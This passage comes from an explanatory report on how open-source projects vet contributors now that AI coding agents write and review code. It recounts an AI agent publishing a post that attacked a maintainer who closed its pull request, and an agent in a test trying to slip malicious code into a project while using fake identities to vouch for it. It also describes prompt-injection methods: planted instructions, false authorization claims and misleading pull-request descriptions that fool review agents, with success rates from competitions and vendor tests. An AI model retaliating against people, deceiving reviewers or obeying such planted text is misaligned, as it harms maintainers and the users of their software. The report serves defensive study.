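Nobody found malicious code in the account's contributions, and selling services is an ordinary reason to want a good record. Apostol compares the pattern to the xz campaign because the account gained in days a history that would take a human developer months. The comparison is limited because the account made little more than one pull request per repository, so it had a broad record but hardly any history with a particular project. Jia Tan, by contrast, spent months with one maintainer, answering his users and taking on some of his work. Apostol doesn't report that any project gave Kai Gritun additional rights.

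Techdirt's *Why Powerful But Hard To Detect Backdoors Could Become A Routine Problem* relays the argument that language models have cut years of reputation building to months or even weeks. Language models have made patches easier to produce, but they haven't made maintainers quicker to trust people, and the volume of patches may make them slower. Neil (2026), in *Please stop flooding our projects with AI slop to furnish your CV*, suspects that many contributors now use AI to find projects, problems and fixes mainly because a busy profile helps them get a job. A maintainer who shares this suspicion has less reason to be impressed by such a profile.

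A survey of reviewers in *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026) supports this. Reviewers rated what would make a newcomer's AI-written pull request credible. Only 23.4% gave high importance to an active GitHub profile, and 21.3% to a stated wish to contribute more or become a maintainer. Conduct during the review mattered most, such as showing an understanding of the change and providing test results. But reviewers may not act quite as they say they do. *Plausible Is Not Enough* (2026) cites earlier studies of real pull requests in which acceptance was associated with project membership and past contributions.

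Most low-effort attempts also fail. *An Empirical Study of Maintainer-Identified AI Slop Pull Requests* (Vanderose, 2026) found that projects rarely merged pull requests that maintainers had flagged as AI slop, or low-value generated work, and typically closed them within three days. Flagged requests peaked in May 2026. The study covers only what maintainers recognized, so it would miss work as competent as Kai Gritun's. An automatic rule that checks an account's status treats a record built in two weeks the same as one built in ten years.

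### The matplotlib dispute

AI has also made it easier to put pressure on a maintainer. In February 2026 an AI agent called MJ Rathbun offered a speed improvement to matplotlib, a Python charting library with about 130 million downloads a month. Scott Shambaugh, a volunteer maintainer, closed the pull request because the project requires a human who understands each contribution. The agent then published a post that accused him of prejudice and insecurity and used his past contributions to call him a hypocrite. On his blog, in *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me* (2026), Shambaugh called the attack an "autonomous influence operation against a supply chain gatekeeper". According to Larson (2026), in *Automated public shaming of open source maintainers*, the agent seems to have been running for no more than four days.

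The attempt failed, and the code appears to have been harmless. The maintainers later decided the improvement was too fragile to be worth having. But in a second post, Shambaugh estimated that about a quarter of the comments he had seen online sided with the agent. He thought the agent had probably acted on its own but allowed that a person might have prompted it. The operator later came forward anonymously and called the project a "social experiment", according to The Decoder's *The operator behind the AI agent that defamed an open-source developer*. Longterm Wiki reproduces part of a later post in which Shambaugh says the operator never explained why the agent kept running for six days after the attack on him.

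Kumar and Ens had to keep writing to Collin for weeks, but MJ Rathbun's operator apparently didn't have to spend any time on Shambaugh. An agent in Shambaugh's place would have no reputation to worry about, but if it searched the web for background, it might take a post like the one about Shambaugh as fact. Shambaugh raised this possibility, and a day later he found that the news site Ars Technica had printed invented quotes attributed to him. The site admitted that they came from an AI tool.

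The UK AI Security Institute's *Incident Report* describes a test the institute ran in July 2026 with some safeguards off. During the test, an agent running Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 tried to get malicious code into a real open-source project and used fake identities to vouch for it. A human maintainer refused the change.

### No slow campaign against an agent is publicly known

The targets in these cases were human maintainers. No public report describes anyone building up standing with a project over weeks or months to mislead its agent. The GitHub census found no such case either.

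This is some evidence that such campaigns are rare. Security companies compete to find attacks on agents, and attackers have had little reason to be patient when a single issue may have been enough to expose Cline's publishing tokens. That could change if vendors block the quick methods.

The absence of known cases is weak evidence that a slow campaign would fail. GitHub released Copilot's coding agent in May 2025. If someone had started a campaign that day and taken as long as the xz attacker, the harmful code would not arrive until September 2027. A finished campaign might also be hard to recognize, because the project's history would show only a bug report, a fix and a maintainer's approval. If the agent had only removed a security check, the change might not cause the kind of side effects that exposed the xz and event-stream attacks.

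Experiments haven't settled the question either. *MemoryDojo* (2026) tests how harmful text from a single tool result affects the later work of agents with a shared memory, over as many as 60 sessions. That is long for such a test, but the harmful text arrives all at once, and nobody earns the agent's trust first. No published study seems to have given an account a record of honest contributions and then measured whether a project's agent became easier to mislead. Shahriar and colleagues came closest, but they used one sentence about the author in place of years of work.

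## Which ways of vetting contributors still work when the developer is an agent?

Open-source projects have long let anyone with an account report a bug, but a stranger who wants to change the code has to submit a patch, answer questions about it and wait for a maintainer to merge it. This made sense as long as a report had no effect until someone the project trusted had read it and written the code.

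When an agent writes the code, the person who files the issue gains some of a contributor's influence without any of the vetting. GitHub limits this influence once a pull request exists. According to GitHub's *Copilot coding agent* (2025), Copilot changes its own pull request only when someone with write access mentions Copilot in a comment. Other people can leave feedback, but a maintainer decides whether Copilot acts on it. However, an outsider's words in the original issue become part of the task as soon as a maintainer assigns the issue to Copilot.

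Projects designed most of their vetting for people who submit code. The table shows how much each practice would have helped against the xz attacker, and whether it protects an agent that reads issues, writes code or reviews changes.

| Practice | Against the xz attacker | Agent reading issues | Agent writing code | Agent reviewing changes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Commit rights earned over time | No, Jia Tan earned them | No | Yes, if the agent can't merge | Yes, if its approval doesn't count |
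| Identity checks | Perhaps as a deterrent | Only if they cover reporters | Indirectly, by making a person answerable | No |
| Review by a second person | Probably not enough | No | Yes | Yes, if a person also reviews |
| Approval before workflows run | No | No | Yes | For newcomers' pull requests |
| Vouching lists | No, Collin would have vouched | Only if they cover issues | No | Against strangers |
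| Limits on pull requests | Only a complete ban | No | No | Against strangers |
| Disclosure of AI use | No | No | Slightly | No |

### Commit rights and the value of a good record

In most projects, people earn the right to merge changes by sending patches until the maintainers trust them. In *Changing How We Develop Ladybird*, a post about an open-source web browser, Kling (2026) describes how contributors used to turn up, do the work, take responsibility for it and stay, so that "trust emerged from the work itself". Jia Tan earned the trust of the xz compression project in the same way, then used it to put a backdoor in the software.

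Granting contributors more rights as they earn trust suits an agent that writes code, because the project never has to give the agent more rights. Copilot's thousandth pull request can require the same approval as its first. But the practice does little to protect an agent that reads issues, since even a maintainer with full rights can pass it a stranger's text without noticing anything wrong.

A good record is evidence of good faith only if honest people are more likely to have one than attackers are. Suppose that half of honest newcomers have ten merged patches after a year, and that one attacker in fifty would do that much work. Such a record should then multiply a maintainer's odds that a newcomer is honest by 25. If AI lets one attacker in four produce the same record, the factor drops to two, and it would be only four even if AI also helped every honest newcomer reach ten patches. These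 numbers are invented, but they show how a record can become much weaker evidence while most people who have one are still honest. An attacker as patient as Jia Tan does whatever an honest helper would do, so the record gave Collin almost no evidence of good faith.

People were padding their contribution records before coding agents made it easy. *Reputation Farming Using Closed Github Issues / PRs* (Solar Designer, 2024) quotes and discusses a June 2024 alert from the Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF). Maintainers had noticed accounts commenting on or approving already closed issues and pull requests, which could make the accounts look like contributors to those projects. A follow-up message described a pull request that Linus Torvalds, the creator of Linux, appeared to have merged on GitHub, although the Linux kernel never accepts changes that way.

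The alert asked maintainers to watch for people trying to gain trust illegitimately and to lock old threads. Solar Designer disliked the advice to lock threads because late follow-ups are sometimes useful. Locking also helps a project whose agents search old issues, since strangers can't add new text to a locked thread. A maintainer who looks into a padded contribution record can usually see how little substance it has, which a script that counts contributions would miss.

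Agents have since made real contributions easy to produce too. Kling writes that a substantial patch used to imply substantial effort, which was a reasonable sign of good faith, but no longer does. Kai Gritun's merged patches were real work, so a maintainer who checked every one would have found no padding.

### Identity checks

Some projects also check contributors' identities. Debian normally requires people who want to upload packages to have their cryptographic key signed by existing members, who usually meet them and look at an identity document first. *On the Feasibility of Stealthily Introducing Vulnerabilities in Open-Source Software*, a paper about the Linux kernel that Wu and Lu later withdrew, recommended that projects verify contributors' identities and have them promise not to introduce bugs intentionally, though such a promise seems unlikely to deter anyone who plans to introduce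 them.

An identity check would have demanded more new effort from the xz attacker than any of the other practices, because Jia Tan was apparently only a name and some accounts. It might have put off a criminal working alone, but a government agency could probably have supplied a person with convincing identity documents. Debian's identity checks were in force during the attack, but they covered the people who package xz for Debian, and the backdoor came from xz's own developers. Identity checks also don't help when someone else is using the right person's account, as happened with Saayman's.

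An agent has no identity document, so a project can only check the person responsible for it. AutoGPT does a light version of this by requiring contributors to sign a contributor license agreement, which sets the legal terms of a contribution. To sign, they have to open a browser and log in to GitHub through a separate site. Tindle told GitHub in May 2026 that agents were bad at this, and that most maintainers don't want an agent logged in to GitHub with broad access anyway. AutoGPT closes pull requests that are still unsigned after a week. The signing requirement involves a human for as long as agents remain bad at it, but it doesn't establish who that person is or whether they have read the code.

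Verifying the identity of everyone who files an issue would protect agents that read issues only a little better, because a verified reporter can still ask in good faith for something unsafe. It would also deter many bug reports, since people are unlikely to show a stranger their passport to report a crash.

### What the University of Minnesota's test says about review

Many projects require someone other than the author to read and approve a change before it is merged. In xz, this rule would have required Collin to approve the pull requests that Jia Tan merged alone. But Collin was overworked and trusted Jia Tan, and he could not have checked the test files by reading them. Part of the backdoor also wasn't in the repository. A second reviewer would have made the attack riskier, though probably not impossible.

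Kokkonis, Marcozzi and Zacchiroli write in *Not In My Git Yard* (2026) that only luck and manual review stopped the known attempts to put backdoors into widely used projects. In August 2020, Wu and Lu of the University of Minnesota tried to test how well review protects the Linux kernel. They emailed its developers small patches that each fixed a minor problem but, they say, also introduced a serious memory error. They sent the patches from an account that did not reveal their identities.

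Wu and Lu describe three flawed patches, each changing fewer than five lines. Once a maintainer replied that a patch looked good, Wu and Lu would point out the flaw, ask the maintainer not to apply the patch and supply a correct one. They concluded that an attacker could realistically get such bugs into the kernel.

IEEE S&P, the conference that had accepted the paper, later examined the patches. Its program committee (2021) counted five, sent from two anonymous addresses. The researchers had sent one by accident, and another was a valid fix that the kernel developers accepted. The other three were flawed, and the developers accepted none of them, though not necessarily because of the planted bugs. The committee found the paper's description ambiguous and in places misleading, and thought the experiments did not convincingly support the paper's main claims. According to the University of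 Minnesota's *Statement from Computer Science & Engineering confirming Linux Technical Advisory Board findings* (2021), the study included four patches, one of them valid, and none got past review.

One kernel reviewer disputes that the bug he was said to have missed was a bug. In *Looking back at the UMN episode*, a comment on LWN, error27 (2021) recalls finding other mistakes in a patch. The researchers then told him he had missed the one they planted. He explained why that part of the code was safe, and they disagreed.

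Reviewers accepted none of the three flawed patches, which is a better result than most retellings of the study suggest. But three patches are far too few to estimate a rate, and a reviewer who rejects a patch for a reason other than the planted flaw might accept the next version with the flaw still in it.

The paper's other evidence came from honest mistakes. For one kind of memory error, Wu and Lu counted how many flawed patches reviewers had blocked between January 2015 and August 2020 and how many had slipped into the kernel. Reviewers had blocked 56.6% of the known flawed patches in a comparison group, and between 19.4% and 42% in four groups of errors that are harder to analyze. Wu and Lu call these rates upper bounds because nobody has found all the errors that got through. The rates could also be too low, since a reviewer can reject a bad patch without anyone recording that it contained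 this kind of error. The paper was withdrawn, but its figures fit the common experience that review finds many bugs and misses many others.

In the Minnesota study, the kernel's reviewers were reviewing unsolicited patches from a stranger. Someone who reviews an agent's patch has often asked for it, or has a colleague who did, so the Minnesota results may overstate how likely reviewers are to catch an unsafe patch from an agent.

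### The ethical objections

The study also shows why researchers should not run this kind of test on real maintainers. After Lu announced the paper on Twitter, a group of security researchers complained to the conference in *Ethics concerns about paper accepted for publication* that the study involved experimenting on open-source developers. The university's ethics board had decided that the study was not human-subjects research, but only after the experiment was over and the conference had accepted the paper. The conference later found that the board had received too little detail about the experiment.

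Its committee objected to the deception, the failure to debrief the people involved and the risk of accidentally putting bugs into critical software. It thought a controlled experiment on a simulated project would have produced equal or better science with much less potential for harm. The later studies of crafted bug reports did roughly that, using copies of real projects.

In April 2021, another member of the same research group sent the kernel a faulty patch. According to LWN, one developer questioned it the next day and another rejected it the day after that. Greg Kroah-Hartman, a senior kernel maintainer, accused the group of knowingly submitting invalid patches and announced a ban on the university's contributions. The university says the new patches were poor but sent in good faith. In *An open letter to the Linux community* (2021), its researchers defended 190 earlier patches as fixes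 for real bugs. Kernel developers still re-reviewed the university's past work. A reader commented under LWN's *The TAB report on the UMN affair* (2021) that the official report thanks 85 of them.

Readers in the same discussion disagreed about how serious the offense was. One of those who had complained to the conference argued that wasting someone's time in an experiment they never agreed to is already a harm. Another thought the comparison with medical experiments was exaggerated and pointed out that a real attacker would not have published a paper about it. Wu and Lu withdrew the paper, and the university apologized for what it called an "ill-conceived" study.

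### Who counts as the author of an agent's change?

Requiring review by a second person works only if it's clear who the first person is. When a maintainer assigns an issue to Copilot, the reporter describes the problem, the maintainer authorizes the work and Copilot writes the code. GitHub counts the pull request as written by a bot. If only authorship mattered, the maintainer could approve it as the second reviewer, and one person could satisfy a rule meant to involve two.

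GitHub's current rules prevent this by treating the person who assigned the issue much like an author. According to GitHub's *Review output from Copilot*, if a repository requires approvals, an approval from the person who asked Copilot for the change doesn't count toward the required number. Microsoft's *Assigning, tracking, and troubleshooting Copilot coding agent tasks* gives an older version of the rule, in which that person can't approve the change at all, to ensure an independent review.

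The rule only applies where a project requires approvals. If Ana and Ben maintain the date-reading library with one required approval and Ana assigns the leap-day bug to an agent, Ben has to approve the fix. Without that requirement, Ana can merge it alone. A project with one maintainer can hardly require a second person's approval, so an overworked volunteer running a project alone doesn't have this protection.

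The exception for Copilot's own approvals, introduced in September 2026, also weakens the rule, because an administrator can let the review agent approve changes in Ben's place. Companies can prohibit this for all their repositories at once. According to GitHub, every review Copilot writes now includes an assessment of whether the change is ready for approval, even where Copilot can't approve anything. The assessment doesn't count toward the requirement, but a reviewer in a hurry may still rely on it.

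Each Linux kernel patch carries a line in which the sender certifies, among other things, that they have the right to submit it. The kernel's *AI Coding Assistants* states that only humans can legally make this certification. The person who submits a patch must review all AI-generated code in it and take full responsibility, and the assistant "must never send anything itself". At Ladybird, Kling similarly thinks it doesn't matter whether someone typed the code by hand, as long as the person who introduces it answers for the consequences.

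These rules settle who is accountable, which gives that person a reason to read the code carefully. They don't give any role to the reporter, who may have decided most of what the change does. A project that wants an independent review should therefore choose a second reviewer who wrote neither the original issue nor the patch, and who scrutinizes both equally.

### Approval before workflows run

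Running a project's workflows on a stranger's code can expose the project's secrets even if nobody merges the code. In April 2021, GitHub began requiring someone with write access to approve workflow runs on pull requests from first-time contributors. According to GitHub's *Approving workflow runs from forks*, projects can configure this requirement, and GitHub deletes runs that have waited more than 30 days for approval.

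This would not have stopped the xz backdoor, because Jia Tan was no longer a newcomer when it went in, and the attack did not depend on getting the project's workflows to run a stranger's code.

Requiring approval before a contributor's workflows run also works well for coding agents, because GitHub treats Copilot like an outside contributor however long a project has used it. By default, a person must approve workflow runs on each of Copilot's changes, and GitHub advises looking especially closely at changes to workflow files. This slows Copilot down, since it can't get test results until someone approves the run. In March 2026, GitHub added a setting that lets administrators skip the approval (*Optionally skip approval for Copilot coding agent Actions workflows*, 2026). A project that turns it on risks running a misled agent's code with access to the project's secrets before anyone has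 reviewed it.

The same approval can protect a review agent that runs inside a workflow, because the agent can't read a newcomer's pull request until a maintainer lets the workflow start. New issues don't need this approval. The closest equivalent for them is the rule that only people with write access can start an agent. Cline had turned this rule off for its triage workflow. When the rule is on, a maintainer can at least read a stranger's issue before the agent does.

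### Disclosure of AI-written code

Some projects ask contributors to declare that AI helped with their work. In the Linux kernel, the idea came out of a 2025 meeting of maintainers. Sasha Levin, who had pushed for a common policy, promised to write one but did not commit to enforcing it, according to It's FOSS's *AI Code Gets Approved in the Linux Kernel… But With Strings Attached* (2026). Under the resulting document, released with Linux 7.0, contributors should add a line to each AI-assisted patch naming the AI tool and the model version.

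By July 2026, the kernel's developers were arguing about the attribution line. One proposal was to write only "LLM", because naming models gave companies free advertising and gave reviewers little information. Corbet (2026), in *coding-assistants*, passed this proposal on but hesitated to apply it without a consensus, and mentioned that at least one maintainer was removing the lines from patches. *Documentation*, a separate proposal from the same month, would have deleted the requirement to include the line. A copy of the policy from September has the shorter line. By November, the version on the kernel's documentation site no longer had a section on attribution, but it still required a human to take responsibility.

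Disclosure works best with people who have no reason to hide anything. AutoGPT's maintainers could easily spot pull requests from Claude because they carried a line naming it. A dishonest contributor, or anyone who thinks maintainers will treat AI-written work more harshly, can leave the line out. A disclosure rule would not have helped against the xz attack. The maintainers who merged Kai Gritun's patches didn't know that an agent had written them.

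Labeling code as AI-written can help a reviewer decide how closely to read it. During the Linux kernel debate over these labels, Konstantin Ryabitsev suggested that they could also include what the model had done, such as designing the change or writing its tests. He had found it easy to teach an agent to add this. Neither version of the label shows whose request the agent was carrying out. If the request came from a public issue, a link to the issue and the name of the maintainer who accepted it would be more useful for catching a misleading request.

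### Vouching lists and limits on pull requests

In February 2026, Mitchell Hashimoto released Vouch, a system meant to replace some of the trust that contributors used to earn through effort. According to Willison (2026), people can't contribute to a project that uses Vouch until someone vouches for them. Contributors can vouch for someone in a comment or "denounce" them to block them, and each project decides who may do this and on what grounds. It's FOSS's *Mitchell Hashimoto Launches 'Vouch' to Fight AI Slop in Open Source Ecosystem* adds that the system can automatically close pull requests from people who aren't on a project's list of vouched contributors, and that projects can combine their lists.

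Vouching should stop most of the careless contributions that prompted it. It probably would not have stopped Jia Tan, because Collin trusted the account and would surely have vouched for it. When projects share their lists, one project's warning can protect many others, but an attacker who wins over one maintainer may also gain trust more easily at the other projects.

A list of vouched contributors helps a review agent if it is used to close a stranger's pull request before the agent reads it. It helps an agent that reads issues only if the project also checks the people who file them. It's FOSS describes Vouch's GitHub integration as checking pull requests.

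GitHub added blunter controls over the same year. In February, GitHub (2026) let projects turn off pull requests or accept them only from people with write access. In June, GitHub (2026) let projects limit how many pull requests an outsider can have open at once, with a bypass list for people they trust. According to GitHub's *How pull request limits are cutting down the noise*, pull requests opened by someone's agent count toward that person's limit. The limit protects maintainers from a flood of pull requests in their own repository, but it would hardly have affected Kai Gritun, who rarely sent a project more than one pull request, or Jia Tan, who sent patches at an ordinary pace.

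Ladybird went furthest when Kling announced in June 2026 that the project would close every open pull request from the public and accept no new ones, because "one well-disguised vulnerability is all an attacker needs" in a browser. He also ruled out patches sent through issues, comments or email. If xz had done this in 2021, Collin would still have needed help and would have had to choose a helper some other way. Kling doesn't explain in his post how Ladybird will choose its future maintainers.

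Ladybird still welcomes clear bug reports, and Kling writes that its developers use AI tools every day. A maintainer who gives one of those reports to an agent has to judge the request as carefully as they once judged a patch.

Since late June 2026, projects on GitHub have also been able to let only people with write access open issues. The restriction covers issues created through Copilot or from a discussion (GitHub, 2026). It is the only contributor control on the platform that directly closes the gap between reporting and contributing. GitHub's announcement mentions no restriction on comments, so a project that wants to keep all outside text away from its agent would have to limit comments separately.

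### What newcomers and small projects lose

Refusing outside contributions also excludes honest people. Kling acknowledges that many of Ladybird's developers came into open source by sending patches to projects they cared about, and that outsiders had contributed a lot to the browser. In *AI is destroying Open Source, and it's not even good yet*, Geerling (2026), who manages more than 300 open-source projects, says pull requests made GitHub popular and expects a growing number of projects to turn them off.

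He sympathizes with the maintainers, though, and his example shows that reports can also overwhelm a project. Daniel Stenberg, who maintains the download tool curl, stopped paying rewards for vulnerability reports after the share of useful ones fell from 15% to 5%. A project that has closed its pull requests still has to find the good reports among the bad ones, and an agent that sorts them will read them all.

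Tindle prefers to keep AutoGPT open to outside contributions and make contributors do more of the work. He regards someone spending their own money on having an agent improve the project as "somebody else paying for your compute". For example, AutoGPT requires tests that cover 80% of backend code, and an agent whose pull request is blocked often writes the missing tests. Tindle reports that the project now almost never gets pull requests that don't work. Most of the problematic ones work but don't fit the project's plans.

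AutoGPT's requirements work well against careless contributions but less well against deception. In the experiments with crafted bug reports, many unsafe patches passed the project's tests, so a deceptive contributor could meet these requirements too. Tindle also points out that whoever merges a change has to maintain it forever. He sometimes closes a contributor's pull request and builds the feature himself, and he suggests naming the contributor as a co-author where that makes sense. This is kind to newcomers, but it also adds to a contribution record that another maintainer may later treat as evidence that the contributor can be trusted.

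Large projects can make up for some of what they lose by paying developers, meeting candidates in person and finding a second reviewer for every change. A small project often depends on whoever volunteers, and if it accepts only people it already knows, it may never find anyone to share the work. A rule like Ladybird's would have kept Jia Tan out of xz in 2022, but also any honest volunteer who wanted to help Collin.

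## Can models and filters recognize a manipulative request?

A project that can't vet everyone who files an issue can still try to catch dishonest issues, either by filtering the text before the agent reads it or by relying on the agent's own model to detect them. Models have become much better at resisting planted instructions, but false statements are harder to detect because they can read exactly like true ones.

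### OpenAI's comparison with social engineering

OpenAI's *Designing AI agents to resist prompt injection* (2026) describes early attacks that only required adding an instruction to a Wikipedia article, which models that visited the page often obeyed. As models learned to resist this, attackers began to surround their instructions with a believable story. OpenAI's example is an email that outside researchers reported in 2025. It read like a colleague's follow-up to a restructuring meeting and claimed that the recipient's AI assistant had permission to submit an employee's details to a compliance system. In testing, the attack worked half the time.

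Many security companies recommend a filter that classifies incoming text as malicious or normal. OpenAI writes that such filters usually miss attacks like this email, because catching them is as hard as detecting a lie, often without the necessary context. Suppose someone reports that the date-reading library rejects valid files from their employer's payroll system. The filter receives only the report, which would contain the same words whether or not the payroll system existed.

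OpenAI compares an agent to a customer service worker who can give refunds. The worker's employer expects some customers to lie and doesn't count on the worker to catch every one, so it caps the refunds. OpenAI concludes that agents need similar limits. It expects a maximally intelligent model to resist social engineering better than a person would, but adds that using one won't always be feasible or worth the cost.

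### Does the comparison mislead?

In December 2025, OpenAI compared prompt injection to scams, writing that neither was likely to be fully "solved", as Fortune (2025) reported. The Decoder's *OpenAI admits prompt injection may never be fully solved* called the comparison misleading because scams exploit human weaknesses such as trust and time pressure, while prompt injection exploits models' inability to reliably tell a user's instructions from an attacker's, which is a technical flaw. Training can help people spot scams, but only the vendor can fix the model. The Decoder argued that OpenAI was shifting responsibility to users, or at least suggesting that it's acceptable for agents to fall for scams because people do too.

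This is a good objection for planted instructions. A maintainer who reads a bug report telling them to hand over a password knows that the reporter wrote it, and has no reason to obey. A model can lose track of who wrote the instruction, and calling that failure social engineering makes an engineering defect sound like a normal human weakness.

But the objection doesn't cover misleading requests. Even if a vendor found a perfect way to separate instructions from data, the agent would know only that the payroll story came from a stranger. It would still have to decide whether to believe it and whether to change the code because of it. Collin always knew which messages came from Jia Tan, but that didn't protect him.

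OpenAI's March post mostly addresses the people who build agents when it discusses responsibility. OpenAI's *Understanding prompt injections* advises users to limit an agent's access, check what the agent asks them to confirm, and give it specific instructions.

### A competition with 272,000 attempts

*How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) describes a large public test of how well agents resist planted instructions. The security company Gray Swan ran it as a three-week competition with $40,000 in prizes, in collaboration with AI companies and the British and American governments' AI institutes. The 464 participants made about 272,000 attempts against 13 models. In each attempt, a participant wrote text for something the agent would read, such as an email, a web page, a code comment or a pull request description. An attempt succeeded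 if the agent took a particular harmful action and, in most scenarios, also gave the user no hint of this in its final answer.

About 3.2% of the attempts succeeded, ranging from 0.5% against Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% against Gemini 2.5 Pro. The rate was 2.51% against coding agents, compared with 3.13% against agents that operate a computer through its screen and 4.82% against agents that use other tools. The researchers built the coding scenarios from real repositories and transcripts, and they suspect that these resembled the models' safety training more closely.

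Repeated attempts are much more likely to succeed than the rate for a single attempt suggests. Participants made about 12,000 attempts on Opus 4.5, and only 0.5% worked, but at least one worked in 13 of the 37 scenarios that counted (35%). The Decoder cites an Anthropic test in which Opus 4.5 fell for targeted attacks more than 30% of the time, presumably also with repeated attempts allowed. The rate per attempt is more relevant to a project worried about a careless stranger, and the rate per scenario to a project with a determined attacker.

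Attackers had several advantages they would rarely have on a public tracker. They saw the whole conversation and knew exactly which action to aim for. The organizers had asked vendors to switch off their separate filters, and most of the models ran without extended reasoning. But attackers could not spread an attack over several exchanges.

More capable models weren't reliably safer. Attack success rates correlated only weakly with scores on a hard science test, and the correlation could have been due to chance. The vendor and its training methods seemed to matter more. Dziemian and colleagues also reran 2,679 successful attacks on all the models. The 44 that had succeeded against Opus 4.5 worked on the other models 44% to 81% of the time, whereas attacks that had succeeded only against weaker models rarely worked on the strongest.

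### What the vendors report

Vendors publish their own test results in system cards, the safety reports that accompany new models. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports a resistance rate of 99.79% against instructions planted in outside content, up from 96.23%, so failures fell from about one in 27 to one in 480. This figure isn't specific to coding. The attacks came from GPT-Red, an automated attacker, and OpenAI also uses this approach to train its models, so the test may partly measure resistance to familiar attacks. OpenAI dropped two older tests because recent models almost always passed them.

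According to Digital Applied (2026), Anthropic's June card for Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 lists a 0.41% success rate in coding for attacks that adapted to the model's responses, compared with 2.09% for Opus 4.8. Anthropic also says Mythos 5 had the best result yet on a prompt injection benchmark by Gray Swan. The competition allows a comparison of two older Google models, because its organizers added Gemini 3 Pro when they reran the successful attacks.

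| Test | Attack success on an older model | Attack success on a newer model |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's adaptive attacks on coding agents | Claude Opus 4.8: 2.09% | Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5: 0.41% |
| OpenAI's automated attacks through outside content | GPT-5.6 Sol: 3.77% | GPT-6 Astra: 0.21% |
| Competition attacks that had already beaten at least one model | Gemini 2.5 Pro: 45% | Gemini 3 Pro: 16% |

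The attacks differ between rows, so the rows don't show which vendor is ahead, but the improvement within each row is large. TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026) reports that GPT-5.6 rarely failed when attacks came directly through chat but failed more often when they came through tools and outside content, as an attack in an issue would.

None of these figures measures how often a model believes a false but ordinary claim. Mythos 5.1, which followed in September, improved again at handling planted instructions. Its relative weakness in Anthropic's automated behavior tests was accepting claims of authorization it couldn't verify, similar to the one in OpenAI's email example.

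### The developer's own wording

The risk also depends on what the developer asks the agent to do. In *Beyond the Payload*, Zhu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) planted harmful scripts in copies of 20 real repositories and ran OpenAI's Codex with GPT-5.4 on them 1,920 times. They counted an attack as successful if a script sent a secret to a test server. Their attacker can change a project's files, which gives them far more access than someone who files an issue.

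The type of task made the biggest difference. Attacks succeeded in 45.5% of runs when the developer asked the agent to run the tests, compared with 24.9% for installing the project, 14.8% for adding a feature and 8.6% for fixing a bug. An agent seems to inspect the setup files when it installs a project, but when told to run tests, it treats the test files as something to execute. The agent warned the user in only about 8% of runs when asked to run the tests, compared with 31% when asked to install the project. Running tests was also the riskiest task when the researchers tried other models and agents, including Claude Code.

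To study wording, the researchers collected prompts that developers had posted on social media and rewrote the tasks in three of the styles they found: chatty and vague, extremely short, and full of typos. Only the short style had a clear effect, lowering the attacks' success rate by about five percentage points. In their example, the agent ran two test commands instead of six and never reached the harmful file, so it was safer only because it did less. Elsewhere, however, the paper attributes the same drop to more thorough exploration. The overall effect of style was barely significant (p = 0.048), and the researchers had chosen these three styles because they stood out in a preliminary run, which tends to exaggerate differences.

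Maintainers therefore don't need to worry much about how they phrase a request. OpenAI's advice to give specific instructions may still be sound, because it concerns how much freedom an agent gets, whereas Zhu and colleagues kept the task the same in every style.

They also tested written security rules, such as a ban on running unverified code. With the rules in place, agents warned users more often, but the attacks didn't clearly succeed less often. In many cases the agents warned users too late to stop the script.

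### Reassuring descriptions and AI reviewers

If a coding agent accepts a false claim, a review agent might still catch the unsafe change. But the review agent usually reads a description of the change along with the code, and two studies have measured how much a reassuring description affects its judgment.

Before their attacks on real review systems, Alexopoulos and colleagues gave six models 497 files, about half with a known vulnerability and half with the fix. They varied only the prompt's claims about the code. Claude Sonnet 4.5 flagged 97.4% of the vulnerable files with a neutral prompt, but 75.5% when the prompt firmly stated that the code was free of a certain type of vulnerability. Claude Opus 4.5's detection rate fell from 95.7% to 88.8%, which could be due to chance. The rate for GPT-4o-mini, a small and much older model, fell from 97.2% to 3.6%.

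The neutral results overstate Sonnet's ability to detect vulnerabilities, because it also flagged 95.7% of the fixed files. With the false reassurance, it flagged 54.9% of the fixed files, and the gap between its flagging rates for vulnerable and fixed files grew from about 2 percentage points to 21. The reassurance seems to have made the model less likely to flag files without making it worse at telling the two groups apart. Not all the flags on fixed files were mistakes, since about a quarter of those the researchers checked by hand pointed to other real bugs. The reassurance still helps an attacker, because the model let more vulnerable files pass.

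Melo, Fogliato and colleagues (2026) tested in *SEVRA-BENCH* whether review agents approve or reject harmful code changes. They reversed 150 past security fixes to bring the vulnerabilities back, then paired each reversal with 15 misleading descriptions, which made 2,250 pull requests. They kept the 1,062 that fooled at least one of two small models. Eight review agents then examined these in a test copy of the project, where they could search the code. The agents' instructions didn't mention security.

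The agents' success depended mostly on whether they could check the description of a change. They often noticed when a description claimed new tests that didn't exist. Claims about something outside the repository, such as an earlier approval, were much more effective, and the weaker models rejected fewer than 35% of changes described this way. Claims of earlier approval also misled GLM-5, a stronger open model, more than any others, though it rejected more than 80% of the same code changes when they came with other descriptions. It could recognize the problem in the code but set it aside because someone else had supposedly dealt with it, much as apparent agreement among strangers helped Jia Tan.

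Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5 resisted manipulation best. Opus called out the deception in about a quarter of its reviews, for example by describing a justification as fabricated. GPT-5.5 did so in fewer than 1% of cases but investigated more than the other models, though a coherent explanation could still persuade it. Even these two models sometimes missed part of the problem. With one kind of memory error, Opus mentioned the security risk in only 30% of cases and GPT-5.5 in only 20%, often because they treated the error as an ordinary bug.

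Every pull request in the test had a misleading description, so the results show which claims work better than others, but not how the agents would have done with honest descriptions. The two small models that selected the cases were also among the eight tested, which makes their results look worse than they would on the full set. All the vulnerabilities were public, and models that had seen them in training may have had an advantage they would lack with a new one.

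Melo and colleagues recommend that a review agent first list what a description claims and then check each claim against the code, the tests and the project's history. This would help with claims that, if true, would leave evidence in those places. A project could also tell its agent to treat an approval it can't find as not given, as a careful human reviewer would.

### What removing hidden text achieves

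A filter that removes hidden text doesn't have to judge whether anyone is lying. With that text gone, the agent reads the same issue as the maintainer who assigned it, so the maintainer has had a chance to object to everything in it. All 43 attacks in the GitHub census depended on text that such a filter would have removed.

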